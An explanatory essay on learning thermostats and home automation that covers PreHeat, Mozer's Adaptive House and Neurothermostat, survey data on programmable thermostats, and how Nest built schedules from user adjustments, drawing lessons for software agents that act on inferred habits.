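# Learning thermostats and smart-home automation: what people's experience of them implies for software agents that act on inferred habits

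## Why designers wanted thermostats that learn

A learning thermostat is a heating and cooling controller that works out its settings from what people in a home do, so nobody has to enter a schedule. Researchers have built such controllers since the 1990s, and the first one for the American mass market, the Nest, went on sale in 2011. Learning thermostats are one type of smart-home system; others run lights and appliances without waiting for a command.

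*PreHeat*, by Scott, Brush and colleagues, describes a controller of this kind that they ran in five family homes from January to April 2011, three in Seattle and two in Cambridge, England. The controller recorded whether anyone was home in each quarter-hour as a string of ones and zeros. To predict the rest of a day, the software compared the string so far with the same hours of earlier days (weekdays with weekdays, weekends with weekends) and kept the five days with the fewest differences. If somebody had been home at 5:30 p.m. on three of those five days, the probability for 5:30 today was three in five, above the threshold of one half that the team had set for heating. The software then calculated when to start the furnace from how fast the house warmed up, without anyone pressing a button or entering a time. A house at 20°C that gains 3°C an hour needs forty minutes to reach 22°C, so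 the furnace would start at 4:50.

This is anticipatory control, which means acting on a prediction of what a person will want before they ask. The 22°C is a setpoint, the target temperature (or brightness, for lamps) that a controller is set to maintain. A setback is an energy-saving setpoint for the hours when people are asleep or away. Occupancy sensing means using motion or other sensors to judge whether anyone is at home. The Cambridge houses had motion sensors in the rooms, while in Seattle each adult carried a radio tag on their house keys. An override is a change by either the person or the system that cancels a setting made by the other. For example, a person overrides the thermostat by turning up the heat during a setback, and the thermostat overrides the person if it returns to the setback an hour later.

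PreHeat outperformed a weekly timetable that each household had checked beforehand. The team switched between the two each day. In Seattle, people spent 84% to 92% less time at home with the temperature more than 1°C below the setpoint on prediction days, and gas use was about the same. In Cambridge, where the system heated room by room, that time fell by 38% in one house and 60% in the other, and gas use fell by 18% and 8% respectively. Users overrode the system 23 times to turn the heating on. Of those overrides, 21 came on timetable days, for example when people were home sick but the timetable listed them as out. The other two happened because the system failed to detect a guest who had no tag and a resident who had left hers in the car.

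Scott and colleagues chose not to collect the occupants' opinions because all five homes belonged to the researchers or their coworkers. The trial is good evidence that heating by prediction can beat a timetable on warmth and gas use, but it provides no evidence of how a family unconnected to the researchers would react to it.

To understand why it was cold, the guest without a tag would have needed to know that the heating responded to keys rather than people. A mental model is a user's working idea of how a system behaves and why. Intelligibility is how far users can tell what a system knows, what it is doing and why. Poor mental models are common even with simple devices. In *How People Actually Use Thermostats*, Meier, Aragon and colleagues collected earlier findings that some people think a thermostat regulates the flow of heat like a dimmer switch, and that some believe constant heating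 costs less than turning the heating off.

Ten years before PreHeat, Edwards and Grinter's *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing* (2001) explained why prediction makes this harder. They described inference as a series of steps. A system can read a state off a sensor (the badge is in the room, so its owner is too), combine readings into a situation (several people are in one room, so they are meeting), guess from the situation what somebody wants, and act on the guess. Errors compound with each step. Their example of a mistake at the first step was a badge left on a desk, almost exactly what happened with the tag in the car. They thought better sensors would fix most such mistakes. They worried far more about guesses at intent, because a system that relies on inference will never be right all the time. In their view, people can live with that if they know what the system will do under a given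 condition, know how it detects the condition, and can override it. An ordinary thermostat easily meets all three requirements, but a controller that matches today against five past days meets only the third unless somebody explains how it works.

### Three ways a home can act unasked

A home can act without a command by following a timetable the user programmed, a rule the user wrote, or a pattern the system learned. A programmable thermostat that drops to 62°F at eleven every night follows a timetable. A trigger-action rule has the form "if this happens, do that", such as "if the front door opens after dark, turn on the hall light". PreHeat acted on a learned pattern, as does Hunches, a feature of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

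In Amazon's example, someone turns off the kitchen light at ten every night and then one night forgets. Alexa can ask whether to turn it off and, with the user's agreement, do so without asking from then on. When the feature came out in 2018, it only made suggestions, and the user had to confirm each one by voice or on a phone, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) announced that customers could soon choose to let Alexa act directly on lights, thermostats, water heaters and robot vacuums.

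Written rules and learned patterns go wrong for different reasons. A written rule usually goes wrong because it leaves out a condition, clashes with another rule, or covers a case its author never thought of, but the author can at least read it and change it. A learned pattern goes wrong when the system treats something a person did once, or for a while, as something to repeat, though the person may never have given an instruction. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, found that early Nest owners were frustrated that the device could not tell their routines from temporary adjustments. People rarely think to label an exception, meaning a one-off action that the system should not treat as part of a routine.

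So a study showing that people write faulty rules is weak evidence about learned patterns, and a better rule editor would not have helped those Nest owners. Industry figures often combine rules and learned patterns. Amazon estimates that "predictive and proactive features like Routines and Hunches" help Alexa start more than 30% of smart-home interactions without the customer saying anything. Customers set up or choose Routines, while Hunches come from learned behavior, so outsiders can't tell from the combined figure how much of it comes from inference.

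### Thermostats that people did not program

Designers turned to learning thermostats because those that ran on a timetable had disappointed them. Thermostats with a clock and a setback became popular in the United States after the 1973 energy crisis, and their digital successors were supposed to lower bills with no loss of comfort. Scott and colleagues cite claimed savings of 10% to 30%, which depended on the owner entering a timetable and leaving it running.

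Many people who had programmable thermostats did not use them to turn down the heat. According to a federal household energy survey cited by Meier and colleagues, 30% of American households had a programmable thermostat by 2005. During the heating season, 60% of those households used it to lower the temperature at night, and only 45% did so during the day.

Those figures are self-reported, and people seem to overstate how much they program their thermostats. In a 2010 survey of 20 low-income households in Wisconsin, 85% of respondents said they used the programming features to raise or lower the temperature. Photographs of their thermostats showed 30% running a program and 45% on "hold". Most of these devices let users override the program in two ways. A temporary override lasts until the next programmed change, while hold lasts until somebody cancels it, and in the meantime the thermostat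 works like a manual one.

The manufacturer Carrier had better data, since it could read its thermostats remotely. Of 35,471 thermostats it monitored in New York and California homes in the early 2000s, 53% were on hold. In California alone the share was 35%, so the habit varied a good deal from place to place. In an online survey by Meier and colleagues, 89% of respondents said they rarely or never set a weekday or weekend program. That survey deserves less weight than Carrier's readings because it had only 81 respondents, recruited through sites such as Facebook and Craigslist.

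The devices were partly to blame. When the same team asked six people to perform simple tasks on two thermostats, four could not open the cover over one model's buttons without help. Interviewees said they left the thermostat alone because they were afraid of messing it up. These problems reduced energy savings. Several field studies found no significant difference in energy use between homes with programmable thermostats and homes without, and people who had never turned the heat down by hand did not start turning it down when they got a device that could do it for them. Energy Star, the US government's efficiency label, stopped certifying programmable thermostats in 2009.

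The 2015 round of the household survey showed much the same thing, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *One in eight U.S. homes uses a programmed thermostat* (2017). More than two-thirds of households with both central air conditioning and a programmable thermostat controlled the temperature without programming the thermostat. Of all households with central air conditioning, 45% picked one summer temperature and mostly left it there. These answers concern cooling, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2005 heating figures. Heating and cooling results from the survey's 2024 round are due in spring 2027, according to EIA's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026).

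In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analyzed records from 1,263 internet-connected Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. In 63.4% of the households, the thermostat ran only the three factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in indoor temperature between them. Their setpoints stayed the same over the years, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, which suggests that these owners set up the device once and never came back to it. The owners had volunteered their data, so they were probably more interested in their thermostats than most people are. Another 3.2% used the same three schedules with steep setbacks, around 65°F at home in winter, 60°F asleep and 58°F away, and ran their heating and cooling far less. The factory schedules left plenty of room for saving, but most owners never adjusted them.

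### Why people avoided schedules

Surveys show how many thermostats are on hold but give little information about why. *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, by Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, reports a diary study that recorded people's reasons. It followed 16 people in six states between September and December 2011, eight with manual thermostats and eight with programmable ones. For three weeks, each participant wrote down when members of the household came, went and slept, how comfortable they felt, and what they changed on the thermostat and why. The researchers also interviewed participants before and after the diary period for background. With only 16 participants, recruited through personal contacts and mailing lists, the study cannot show how common each reason is, but daily entries record small decisions that people forget by the time an interviewer asks.

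Effort was one reason participants did not program their thermostats. One man often waited up to two hours for his house to cool after he got home, but had never tried the program button because he was, he said, "too lazy." Others found the options too rigid. Many thermostats offered one schedule for weekdays and one for weekends, each with a few fixed slots for morning, day, evening and night, which did not fit the participants' weeks. Their routines also kept changing, so a schedule that took trouble to enter would soon be wrong. Some people disliked coming home to a house that was still warming up after a setback, while others forgot to turn the temperature down or did not know that it would save much.

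People who did program their thermostats tended not to change the settings afterward. One woman reviewed hers only twice a year, before winter and before summer. Another woman, who had a manual thermostat, usually raised the heat from 64°F to 70°F when she came home in winter. Once she forgot, and noticed only after her husband had said two days in a row that the house felt cold. She wrote in her diary that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they realize.

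A thermostat that learns seemed to solve most of these problems, because it needs no programming and doesn't have to reduce a week to two kinds of day. PreHeat learned that one Seattle resident came home early roughly every other Tuesday, a pattern no weekday schedule could represent. When the nanny in another house took a second job and the after-school hours changed, nobody thought to change the heating timetable, but PreHeat's predictions gradually shifted to the later arrivals. Nest Labs' *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) gave a simpler commercial reason, arguing that for the vast majority of people, who have no setback schedule, the greatest savings come simply from generating one.

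This reasoning leaves open whether people want the settings they repeat, as the woman who forgot to turn up her heat shows. A thermostat that learned from her adjustments would have recorded 70°F every winter evening and treated it as her preference, but her two evenings at 64°F suggest that the setting was partly habit. A learned schedule is a timetable of setpoints that a device builds from its users' past adjustments. Unlike with a timetable or rule that a person sets, however clumsy, nobody decided to tell the machine to follow it.

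The same gap exists whenever a system acts on an inferred habit, a routine or preference that it derives from the user's behavior and that the user never stated. Software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf and now usually run on a language model, can do this with far more than heating. What happens when a system treats past behavior as an instruction, and does the same happen with software agents? There are about three decades of evidence from homes on the first question.

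## The Adaptive House: a home that learned from its occupant, 1990s to 2005

In the 1990s, Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, fitted his own home with a system that recorded how he adjusted the lights and heating, looked for patterns, and then tried to make the same adjustments before he did. The building was a three-room schoolhouse from 1905 in Marshall, a former mining town just outside Boulder. Mozer explained in *The Neural Network House* (1998) that a renovation in 1992 added nearly five miles of low-voltage wire to carry sensor readings to the computers.

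The house had over 75 sensors, which reported the temperature, light, sound and motion in each room, whether each door and window was open, and how much hot water was flowing. The software could control 22 banks of lights, each with 16 levels of brightness, along with six ceiling fans, two electric heaters, a gas furnace and the water heater. Mozer called the controller ACHE, for "adaptive control of home environments".

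The premise was that the occupant should need no interface beyond ordinary switches and dials. Home automation at the time relied on modes and programs, which people forgot to use. *The Adaptive House*, a set of lecture slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, quotes a 1997 *USA Today* story about a family whose system turned off the water heater during the day. They had no hot water for a bath if nobody remembered to press the "home" button in the evening. In Mozer's house, the occupant would press a light switch only to get more or less light, and the software would learn from that.

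### A price for every complaint

Mozer treated an adjustment as a sign that the controller had failed to satisfy the occupant, and he assigned a price to that failure. He rejected the simplest way to learn from adjustments, which is to copy them, because it ignores the cost of energy. Software that copies adjustments would learn to set a room to 22°C at six if someone did so every evening.

The controller's objective was to minimize the long-run average of two costs:

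J = average over time of [d(x) + e(u)]

Here d(x) is the discomfort cost when the house is in state x, and e(u) is the energy cost of the control decision u. Either one is easy to minimize alone, by keeping the house at 70°F all day or by turning everything off. Mozer expressed both in money so that they could be added. A later set of slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, gave the prices for lighting. Electricity cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the controller incurred a discomfort charge of one cent for each device the occupant adjusted by hand. The controller could therefore justify running a 100-watt lamp for about 83 minutes, which used one cent of electricity, to avoid one such adjustment.

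Timing was harder because lights have to respond quickly. The software would need to reconsider them about every 200 milliseconds, or 18,000 times an hour. With that many decisions, it would be hard to work out which one had annoyed the occupant when he reached for a switch. Mozer's team solved this by having the controller decide only when an event occurred, such as someone entering or leaving a zone (usually a room) or a change in the daylight outside. The time between two events counted as one step, with one decision and one cost.

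The controller learned by a method called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action will cost in each situation. After every decision, the software moved the estimate partway toward the cost it had just incurred. The learning rate was 0.3, so the rule for lighting came down to this:

new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × cost just incurred

Q-learning normally adds an action's later costs, multiplied by a discount factor, to its immediate cost. Mozer set that factor to zero, so the controller chose actions based only on immediate cost. He could do this because a lighting decision has no lasting effect. If the lamp is too dim, the next decision can fix it completely.

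As a simplified example of the rule, suppose a room has one 100-watt lamp with three brightness levels, and the occupant usually stays for twenty minutes and wants full brightness. Electricity for one visit costs 0.24 cents at full brightness and 0.16 or 0.08 cents at the lower levels. The controller starts with no evidence that the occupant cares about the light, so its estimate for each level is just the energy cost.

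| Entry | Off | Low | Medium | Full | Controller's choice | Occupant's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Off | Turns the lamp on |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Low | Turns it up |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Medium | Turns it up |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.24 | Full | Leaves it alone |

The middle columns give each setting's estimated cost in cents before each entry, and the controller always picks the cheapest setting. Each time the occupant overrides a setting, its estimated cost rises by 0.3 cents. By the fourth entry, full brightness is the cheapest. This matches Mozer's description of the real system, which started with the light off, worked upward from the lowest intensity, and needed three or four trials to find the dimmest setting the occupant would accept.

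The controller also tested whether the occupant would accept less light by choosing, on 5% of trials, a dimmer setting than the one it currently estimated to be best. If the occupant did nothing, the estimated cost of the dimmer setting fell. In the example, the occupant would have to leave medium brightness unchanged in four tests before its estimated cost dropped below 0.24 cents. At one test in every twenty entries, that would take about eighty entries, even if every test used medium brightness.

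Mozer's controller differed from a learned schedule mainly because it sometimes tried settings the occupant hadn't chosen, rather than only copying adjustments. In the home of the diarist who forgot to turn up her heat, such a controller could have tried 66°F and discovered that she didn't mind. But it would have learned this by treating her silence as consent, without asking her, and people may leave a setting alone for other reasons. Someone may not adjust a dim lamp because he is carrying groceries or is about to leave the room.

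The rule also could not recognize an exception. Suppose the occupant is content with medium brightness, and a guest turns the lamp up once to look for an earring. The estimated cost of medium rises from 0.16 to 0.46 cents, and the controller chooses full brightness the next time somebody enters under the same conditions. If the occupant accepts the brighter light, the controller must test medium successfully four times before it prefers that setting again. The high learning rate let Mozer train a room in a few visits, but it gave a single unusual evening nearly the same influence as a settled preference.

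### Predicting the next room

The house sent commands to its lights over the power lines, and the system was slow. Even when it correctly decided to turn on a lamp, a person walking into a dark room would be well inside before the lamp came on. Mozer's team therefore trained a neural network, called the anticipator, to predict which zones would become occupied in the next two seconds.

The network had eight outputs, one for each zone of the house, and four times a second it estimated the probability that somebody would enter each empty zone within two seconds. Mozer and colleagues list 107 inputs: 36 averages of motion signals over the last one, three and six seconds, 33 sound readings, 20 door readings, 16 values for which zones were occupied and for how long, and two for the time of day. When the probability for a zone went above 0.7, the lighting controller acted as if the person had already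 arrived. In a later interview, CU Connections' *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, Mozer described getting up from the living-room couch and having a path of lights come on toward the bedroom.

Nobody had to label the training data, because a separate occupancy model used the motion detectors to work out where people were. It treated a zone as occupied until there was motion in a neighboring zone that had been empty, so somebody reading in a chair still counted as present, whereas a plain motion-triggered lamp might have gone out. The team compared the network's predictions with this model, counting an entry the network failed to predict as a miss and a predicted entry that didn't happen as a false alarm. They retrained the network after every 200 new examples. For a miss, the training data included readings from two seconds to a quarter of a second before the entry, so the network could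 learn to recognize the approach earlier.

A miss briefly leaves the occupant in the dark, as he would be in any house before he reached the switch. A false alarm lights an empty room, which wastes power and may distract him. The slides put the cost of either error at a tenth of a cent per device, while the project's papers put it at a full cent, the same as for a user override. Raising the 0.7 threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses.

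The team measured accuracy as the ratio of hits to misses and false alarms combined, and plotted it over about 60,000 training examples. Accuracy was modest, because two seconds of warning from motion, sound and doors is often too little to tell whether a person in a hallway will turn left or right. The house was still livable because each error was small. Software that made errors this often when sending messages or spending money would be useless.

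### The Neurothermostat

Heating needed a different method because its effects take longer. A furnace that starts when the occupant comes home will leave him cold for a while, and heating an empty house wastes energy. *The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1996) describes a controller that planned ahead. Every ten minutes in the simulations, it took fresh readings, calculated the expected cost of each possible sequence of turning the furnace on and off over the next two hours, and carried out only the first step of the cheapest.

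To calculate those costs, the controller had to predict whether anyone would be home. A look-up table recorded the regular part of the occupant's schedule by time of day, and a neural network predicted what the table missed. The network used the time, the day of the week, and how much of the last one, three and six hours someone had been home. It also used how often the house had been occupied around that time on the previous three days and on the same weekday in the past four weeks. A simple physical model of the walls and furnace then predicted the indoor temperature for each plan.

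The team called the discomfort cost "misery" and based it on lost work. They asked how many hours of productivity a person would lose in a day spent in a house 5°C too cold, and multiplied the answer by an hourly wage of $28. Misery was zero when the house was empty or within 1°C of the 22.5°C setpoint. Otherwise, it grew with the square of the number of degrees beyond that margin. An hour at 19.5°C, for example, would cost about 19 cents if the assumed daily loss were one hour, and 56 cents if it were three. Running the furnace for an hour cost about 71 cents.

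The researchers tested the controller on eight months of records from Mozer's house, beginning in September 1994, when it had a single resident. They trained the predictor on five months at a time and tested it on the next month. They compared the controller with a constant 22.5°C, a policy that heated to 22.5°C when someone was home and held 18°C otherwise, and a setback thermostat that followed the occupant's average departure and return times for each day of the week.

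| Heating policy | Daily cost, one-hour loss | Daily cost, three-hour loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant temperature | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Heating when occupied | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Setback thermostat | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The Neurothermostat was about 10% cheaper than its best competitor in both columns. The setback thermostat did worst, even though it was programmed with the occupant's true average hours, which few owners would enter so carefully. Tripling the price of discomfort added $1.62 a day to the setback thermostat's cost and only 28 cents to the Neurothermostat's. A timetable built on averages will often be wrong for someone who comes home at a different time each day.

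People often told the team that their own lives were too irregular to predict. Mozer answered that useful patterns can be too obvious for people to notice. For example, somebody who is out at 3 a.m. will probably still be out at 4 a.m. In a test with artificial schedules, the combined table and network had almost no error when the schedule was fixed. With the most irregular schedule, its error was still about a quarter lower than that of a forecast that assumed nothing would change.

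These dollar figures come from a simulation, not from heating bills. The researchers used real records of the occupant's comings and goings, but they simulated the house, kept the outdoor temperature at 0°C, and gave the controller an exact model of the building and of the occupant's comfort. The totals also combine the cost of gas with an assumed dollar value for discomfort, and Mozer and colleagues pointed out that anyone who cared only about energy could shut off the furnace. The simulation showed that one man's movements were regular enough to be worth predicting. Fifteen years later, the PreHeat trial tested a similar idea with real furnaces and families.

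### Living with it

Unlike the heating simulation, the lighting controller ran in the house while Mozer lived there. A programming error affected the first results, which covered 24 days, so they are poor evidence of how well the method could work. Mozer and colleagues later reported about three months of data, counting only events between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. Over some 8,000 events, the average energy and discomfort costs stayed below half a cent per event.

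Those averages are hard to interpret because the slides don't report the same costs for a period when Mozer lived with ordinary switches or a simple rule. The large potential savings they list, such as 9% to 18% from a single daily furnace setback, are estimates of what such measures can achieve, not readings from his meters. The discomfort figure also leaves out any discomfort he didn't bother to correct.

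The house frustrated Mozer at times, but in the slides he judged it "on balance a win". He also concluded that evaluating the system required living with it every day, because this forced the team to face problems that a demonstration would have hidden, such as how the controller should behave when it is new and has no data. He later told CU Connections that the house had worked a lot better than the Nest, and that he kept it going until a lightning storm destroyed most of the electronics. The two systems never ran side by side, so the comparison with the Nest is his opinion, though he knew his own system very well.

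His team was less sure that the learning was necessary. The slides for *The Adaptive House* end by asking whether people's behavior is regular enough to exploit, and whether a simple set of rules would "do 99% of the job". The simulation answers the first question fairly well, but the second remained open. The second question matters because an occupant can read and correct a simple rule.

### Why lighting was a forgiving problem

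Mozer thought his house worked partly because he had chosen the right things to automate. The occupant could easily correct a wrong decision by using a switch, and a later decision fully undid an earlier one. The controller's choices also did not change what the occupant was doing. For example, he went to the kitchen because he was hungry, whether or not the light was on.

Each condition also made the learning easier. The occupant could easily correct the controller, so his overrides provided plentiful and fairly reliable training data. If correcting a lamp had meant opening a menu, he would have put up with more bad settings, and the controller would have treated them as acceptable. The next decision could undo the last one, so the software could learn from each event separately without considering later effects. His movements did not depend on the controller, so the team could treat them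 as a fixed pattern. The Neurothermostat relied on this too, since it calculated the odds that someone would be home without considering how warm the house was.

Heating met these conditions less well. Turning up the dial corrects a cold house only after the furnace has run for a while, and gas burned to heat an empty house can't be recovered. This is why the heating controller had to plan two hours ahead, while the lighting controller did not plan at all. Neither could do much harm, but the conditions exclude many jobs that people now give to software agents, because one wrong act in those jobs can do far more harm than leaving a house cold for an hour.

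People often suggested that Mozer extend the system to music and television, but he thought this was a bad idea. What someone wants to hear depends on their state of mind, which motion detectors and thermometers reveal little about, so the software would often guess wrong. People also rarely think about the temperature until it bothers them, but they usually know when they want music and can get it by pressing a button. A correct prediction therefore saves them almost no effort, while a wrong one could blast the stereo at somebody concentrating on a hard problem.

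This argument is more useful than a general warning about prediction because it compares automation with the alternative. The case for acting unasked is strongest where people have a steady preference they don't want to think about, sensors can detect the relevant circumstances, and errors cause little trouble. Music fails all three tests. Regular behavior is also not enough to justify automation, since a man who plays jazz on most Friday evenings may still want to choose each time.

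### The occupant adapts

Over time, Mozer began to keep regular hours to suit the house. The heating predictor relied on what he had done in recent days and on the same weekday in earlier weeks. If he kept to a routine, he was more likely to come home to a warm house, and less gas was wasted while he was out. The *Lessons* slides list "mutual adaptation" among the project's findings. People who lived with later thermostats also adapted to them.

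The software treated Mozer's schedule as independent of the controller, which helped make the problem tractable, but the controller was now influencing his schedule. As his hours became more regular, the software's predictions would have improved even with the same algorithm. Someone who looked only at its accuracy could have mistaken this change in his behavior for an improvement in the software's model of him.

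Whether that is a drawback depends on who is adapting and why. Mozer knew what the house was predicting and could decide that a steadier routine was worth it. Someone who did not know how the heating worked might only notice that the house was cold after a late evening at work, and start coming home earlier to avoid it. Counting overrides would not detect this, because a person who changes their plans instead does not touch the dial.

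Mozer was an unusual occupant in other ways. He had designed the controller, knew where its sensors were and what they could detect, and could change the code when something went wrong, so he understood the system about as well as anyone could. He also wanted the project to succeed, which probably made him more patient with it than a paying customer would be. He chose the prices for discomfort and energy himself, so the house balanced the two much as he wished. In a shared home, those prices would favor one person over another. His experience shows that someone can live contentedly with anticipatory control, but it is weak evidence of how often other people would.

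The slides that recommend "Hide the interface" also describe the value of giving occupants information so that they can make informed decisions, with the consequences of turning up the thermostat and a sensor in the bathroom as examples. This finding is more convincing because it goes against the project's premise. Yang and Newman, who considered the project a rare account of actually living with an adaptive home, concluded from it that such systems should educate their occupants, so that people can respond sensibly when part of the system fails. For example, if the lights stop coming on when he walks in, an occupant who knows about the motion detector can blame it and use the switch.

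## How the Nest turned adjustments into a schedule

Unlike Mozer's system, which learned from its own designer in a house he had wired for the purpose, the Nest Learning Thermostat had to learn from strangers, using one device on a wall. Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive who had worked on the iPod, announced it in October 2011 and planned to start selling it in mid-November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tony Fadell feathers his 'nest' with thermostat for the digital age* (2011). It cost $249, when Yang and Newman put the price of an ordinary programmable thermostat at $30 to $40. Owners set the temperature by turning the outer ring, or from a phone or a web page.

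Two of the Nest's features acted without a command. Auto-Schedule built a schedule from the temperatures people set, and Auto-Away changed the temperature to save energy when the house seemed empty. Fortune's *Father of the iPod shows off his new project* (2011) reported at the launch that the thermostat relied on manual adjustments for the first week. After that, it set the temperature itself and revised its schedule as people made further changes.

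### From dial turns to a timetable

Google, which bought Nest in 2014, explains in *How Nest thermostats learn* how the first three generations build a schedule. On the first day, the thermostat holds whatever temperature someone sets until someone changes it. On the second day, it starts following a schedule based on the first day's settings, which the owner can correct by turning the ring. After about a week, it becomes less sensitive to adjustments and changes the schedule only after at least two similar ones. Heating and cooling have separate schedules, so a thermostat installed in winter goes through another week of higher sensitivity when the household first switches to cooling.

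Two similar adjustments can change more than two days:

| When the owner makes similar changes | Days the thermostat then changes |
|---|---|
| Two weekdays in a row | Monday to Friday |
| The same day two weeks in a row | That day every week |
| Saturday and Sunday | Both weekend days |
| A weekday and a weekend day in a row, such as Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

Suppose an owner stays up late on Friday and Saturday and turns the heat up to 72°F at 11 p.m. both nights. By these rules, the thermostat would heat the house to 72°F at 11 p.m. every night of the week. The owner chose 72°F for only two of those nights, and the other five come from the software's guess about what those two had in common.

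Nest disclosed little about its algorithm. Yang and Newman noted in 2013 that the company gave no details, and Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* describes it only as "a series of algorithms and weighted pattern-recognition". Google does say that Auto-Schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once, and that it doesn't alter changes the owner makes directly to the schedule. But Google doesn't give the weights or explain how close two adjustments must be to count as similar. An owner who sets 70°F at 6:00 one evening and 71°F at 6:40 the next can't know whether Auto-Schedule will treat the two as a pattern.

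A patent that Nest's engineers filed in 2012 goes much further. Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller*, set out one possible version step by step. A heating schedule starts with a single setpoint, 68°F at 8 a.m. The thermostat logs the day's adjustments and processes them around midnight:

1. It groups adjustments made less than 30 minutes apart.
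2. It replaces each group with one setpoint, which usually takes the time of the earliest adjustment and the temperature of the latest.
3. It copies the new setpoints to other days of the week.
4. It merges them with the existing schedule, dropping setpoints that would change the temperature by no more than 1°F and thinning out those less than an hour apart.

In the engineers' example, someone sets the thermostat to 76°F at 7:30 in the morning and to 72°F ten minutes later. The thermostat records this as 72°F at 7:30, on the sensible assumption that the second setting was a correction of the first.

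The engineers knew that turning the dial does not always express a preference. Their design ignores adjustments during the initial setup, because new owners often turn the ring just to see what it does. It also gives more weight to an edit of the schedule than to a turn of the dial, since editing takes more effort and so probably reflects a real preference. One optional version would have canceled each user's setting after two hours during the first days, to prompt anyone who still wanted it to set it again. According to Google, the Nest did not do this on its first day, when a setting stayed until somebody changed it.

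After the first phase, the patented design compares each day's setpoints with those of the day before and of the same weekday a week earlier, and copies only those that match. Its rules for which days to change agree with Google's table, so at least that part seems to have been used in the product. A patent can cover designs that a company never builds, so the other details may differ in the thermostats people bought.

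### When nobody moves

Auto-Away on the original Nest used a motion sensor in the wall unit to detect whether anyone was home. When the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat overrode the schedule with a setback temperature that the user had chosen in advance. A software update a year later made the delay variable, as Fadell (2012) explained in *The next generation Nest thermostat*. The setback could begin half an hour after people left if the system had strong evidence that they had gone, but the delay was longer at hours when they were usually home.

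A hallway motion sensor gives the same reading whether the house is empty or somebody is asleep upstairs. Shortening Auto-Away's delay means heating fewer empty houses, but it also lets the house get cold around more people who are sitting still. Using past occupancy to set the delay should reduce both errors in a household with a regular routine. It does little for somebody who is home sick on a workday, a case in which PreHeat's timetable also failed.

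### Temperatures that nobody had chosen

Before the launch, Nest tried and abandoned two designs that were more ambitious than the one it released. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) reports that the company first assumed its users wanted to save energy, so it turned the heating down to temperatures they had never set, which made them unhappy. Nest also tried starting every thermostat with a ready-made schedule, but users overcorrected it and ended up with schedules that wasted more energy than if the thermostat had started with none.

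The second result matters more for any system that learns from corrections. Someone left cold by a schedule they never asked for may turn the dial well past the temperature they want, either to get warm quickly or out of irritation. A thermostat that learns from the dial then stores the overshoot as a preference, even though it was partly a reaction to the thermostat's own behavior.

Nest concluded from these trials that Auto-Schedule should start with an empty schedule, adapt quickly at first, and never choose a temperature the customer had not selected. The company gave no figures for the trials, not even the number of homes, so its account shows that the problem occurred but not how often. The account is still fairly credible, because Nest was selling energy savings and had little to gain from admitting that its attempts to impose them had backfired.

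Mozer's lighting controller tested settings that used less energy, but the second rule prevented Auto-Schedule from doing so. Nest therefore gave up some possible energy savings to avoid annoying people.

That rule also protects people less than it seems to, because it limits which temperatures the thermostat can use but not when. If parents set 74°F on Monday and Tuesday nights for a sick child, Auto-Schedule can apply 74°F on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday and still follow the rule.

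Nest did not apply either rule to its other features. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that automatically changed the temperatures in a customer's schedule over several weeks to save energy, though users could change them back at any time. A cheaper model, the Thermostat E, offered a ready-made schedule during setup, but the owner could decline it.

### Counting silence as approval

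In November 2014 Nest released its first major redesign of the learning software. The old version was too slow to change the schedule after the first few weeks of use. In Nest's example, a customer who installed the thermostat in mid-December liked 72°F at 9 a.m., then a few weeks later began turning it down to 69°F. The old software would not have responded to the change, but the new version used the customer's whole history of adjustments and moved the 9 a.m. setpoint to 69°F.

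The redesigned software also treated an untouched dial as evidence that people were satisfied with the current temperature. It considered the room temperature and whether anyone was home, which kept it from counting an untouched dial in an empty house as a sign of comfort. It also gave more weight than before to adjustments that saved energy, so when a customer turned the heat down, that change was more likely to become part of the schedule.

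Counting the times when nobody adjusts the thermostat gives the software far more data, because people leave it alone for most of the day. But inaction is as ambiguous here as it was with Mozer's lights. People who leave the dial alone may be asleep, have put on a sweater, or want to avoid an argument with whoever set it. One of Yang and Newman's participants used to wear a sweatshirt indoors even in summer because her thermostat before the Nest was too confusing to adjust. Software that took her inaction as satisfaction would have kept the house too cold for her all summer.

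Turning the Nest's ring is much easier, but a person still has to be near it or have the app, know they are allowed to change the setting, and care enough to do it. In a shared home, only one resident may meet all these conditions, and the software would then treat everyone else's lack of adjustments as agreement with that person.

### The placebo trial

Nest tested the redesign on customers for six weeks in late summer, when most were running their air conditioning. It told all of them that they were getting a new version of Auto-Schedule, but half of them, the placebo group, kept the original software. This is a better design than most product tests because it separates the effect of the software from the effect of expecting an improvement.

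| Measure | Original software (placebo) | Redesigned software |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature adjustments | 33.31 | 30.74 |
| Average schedule edits | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Preferred the "new" version | 36% | 46% |
| No preference | 50% | 38% |
| Preferred the previous version | 14% | 16% |

People with the redesign adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often. The gains were small in absolute terms. Households with the new software made about one fewer adjustment every 16 days and still turned the dial about five times a week. Nest did not report how many people took part or how much their behavior varied, so chance could account for some or all of the difference.

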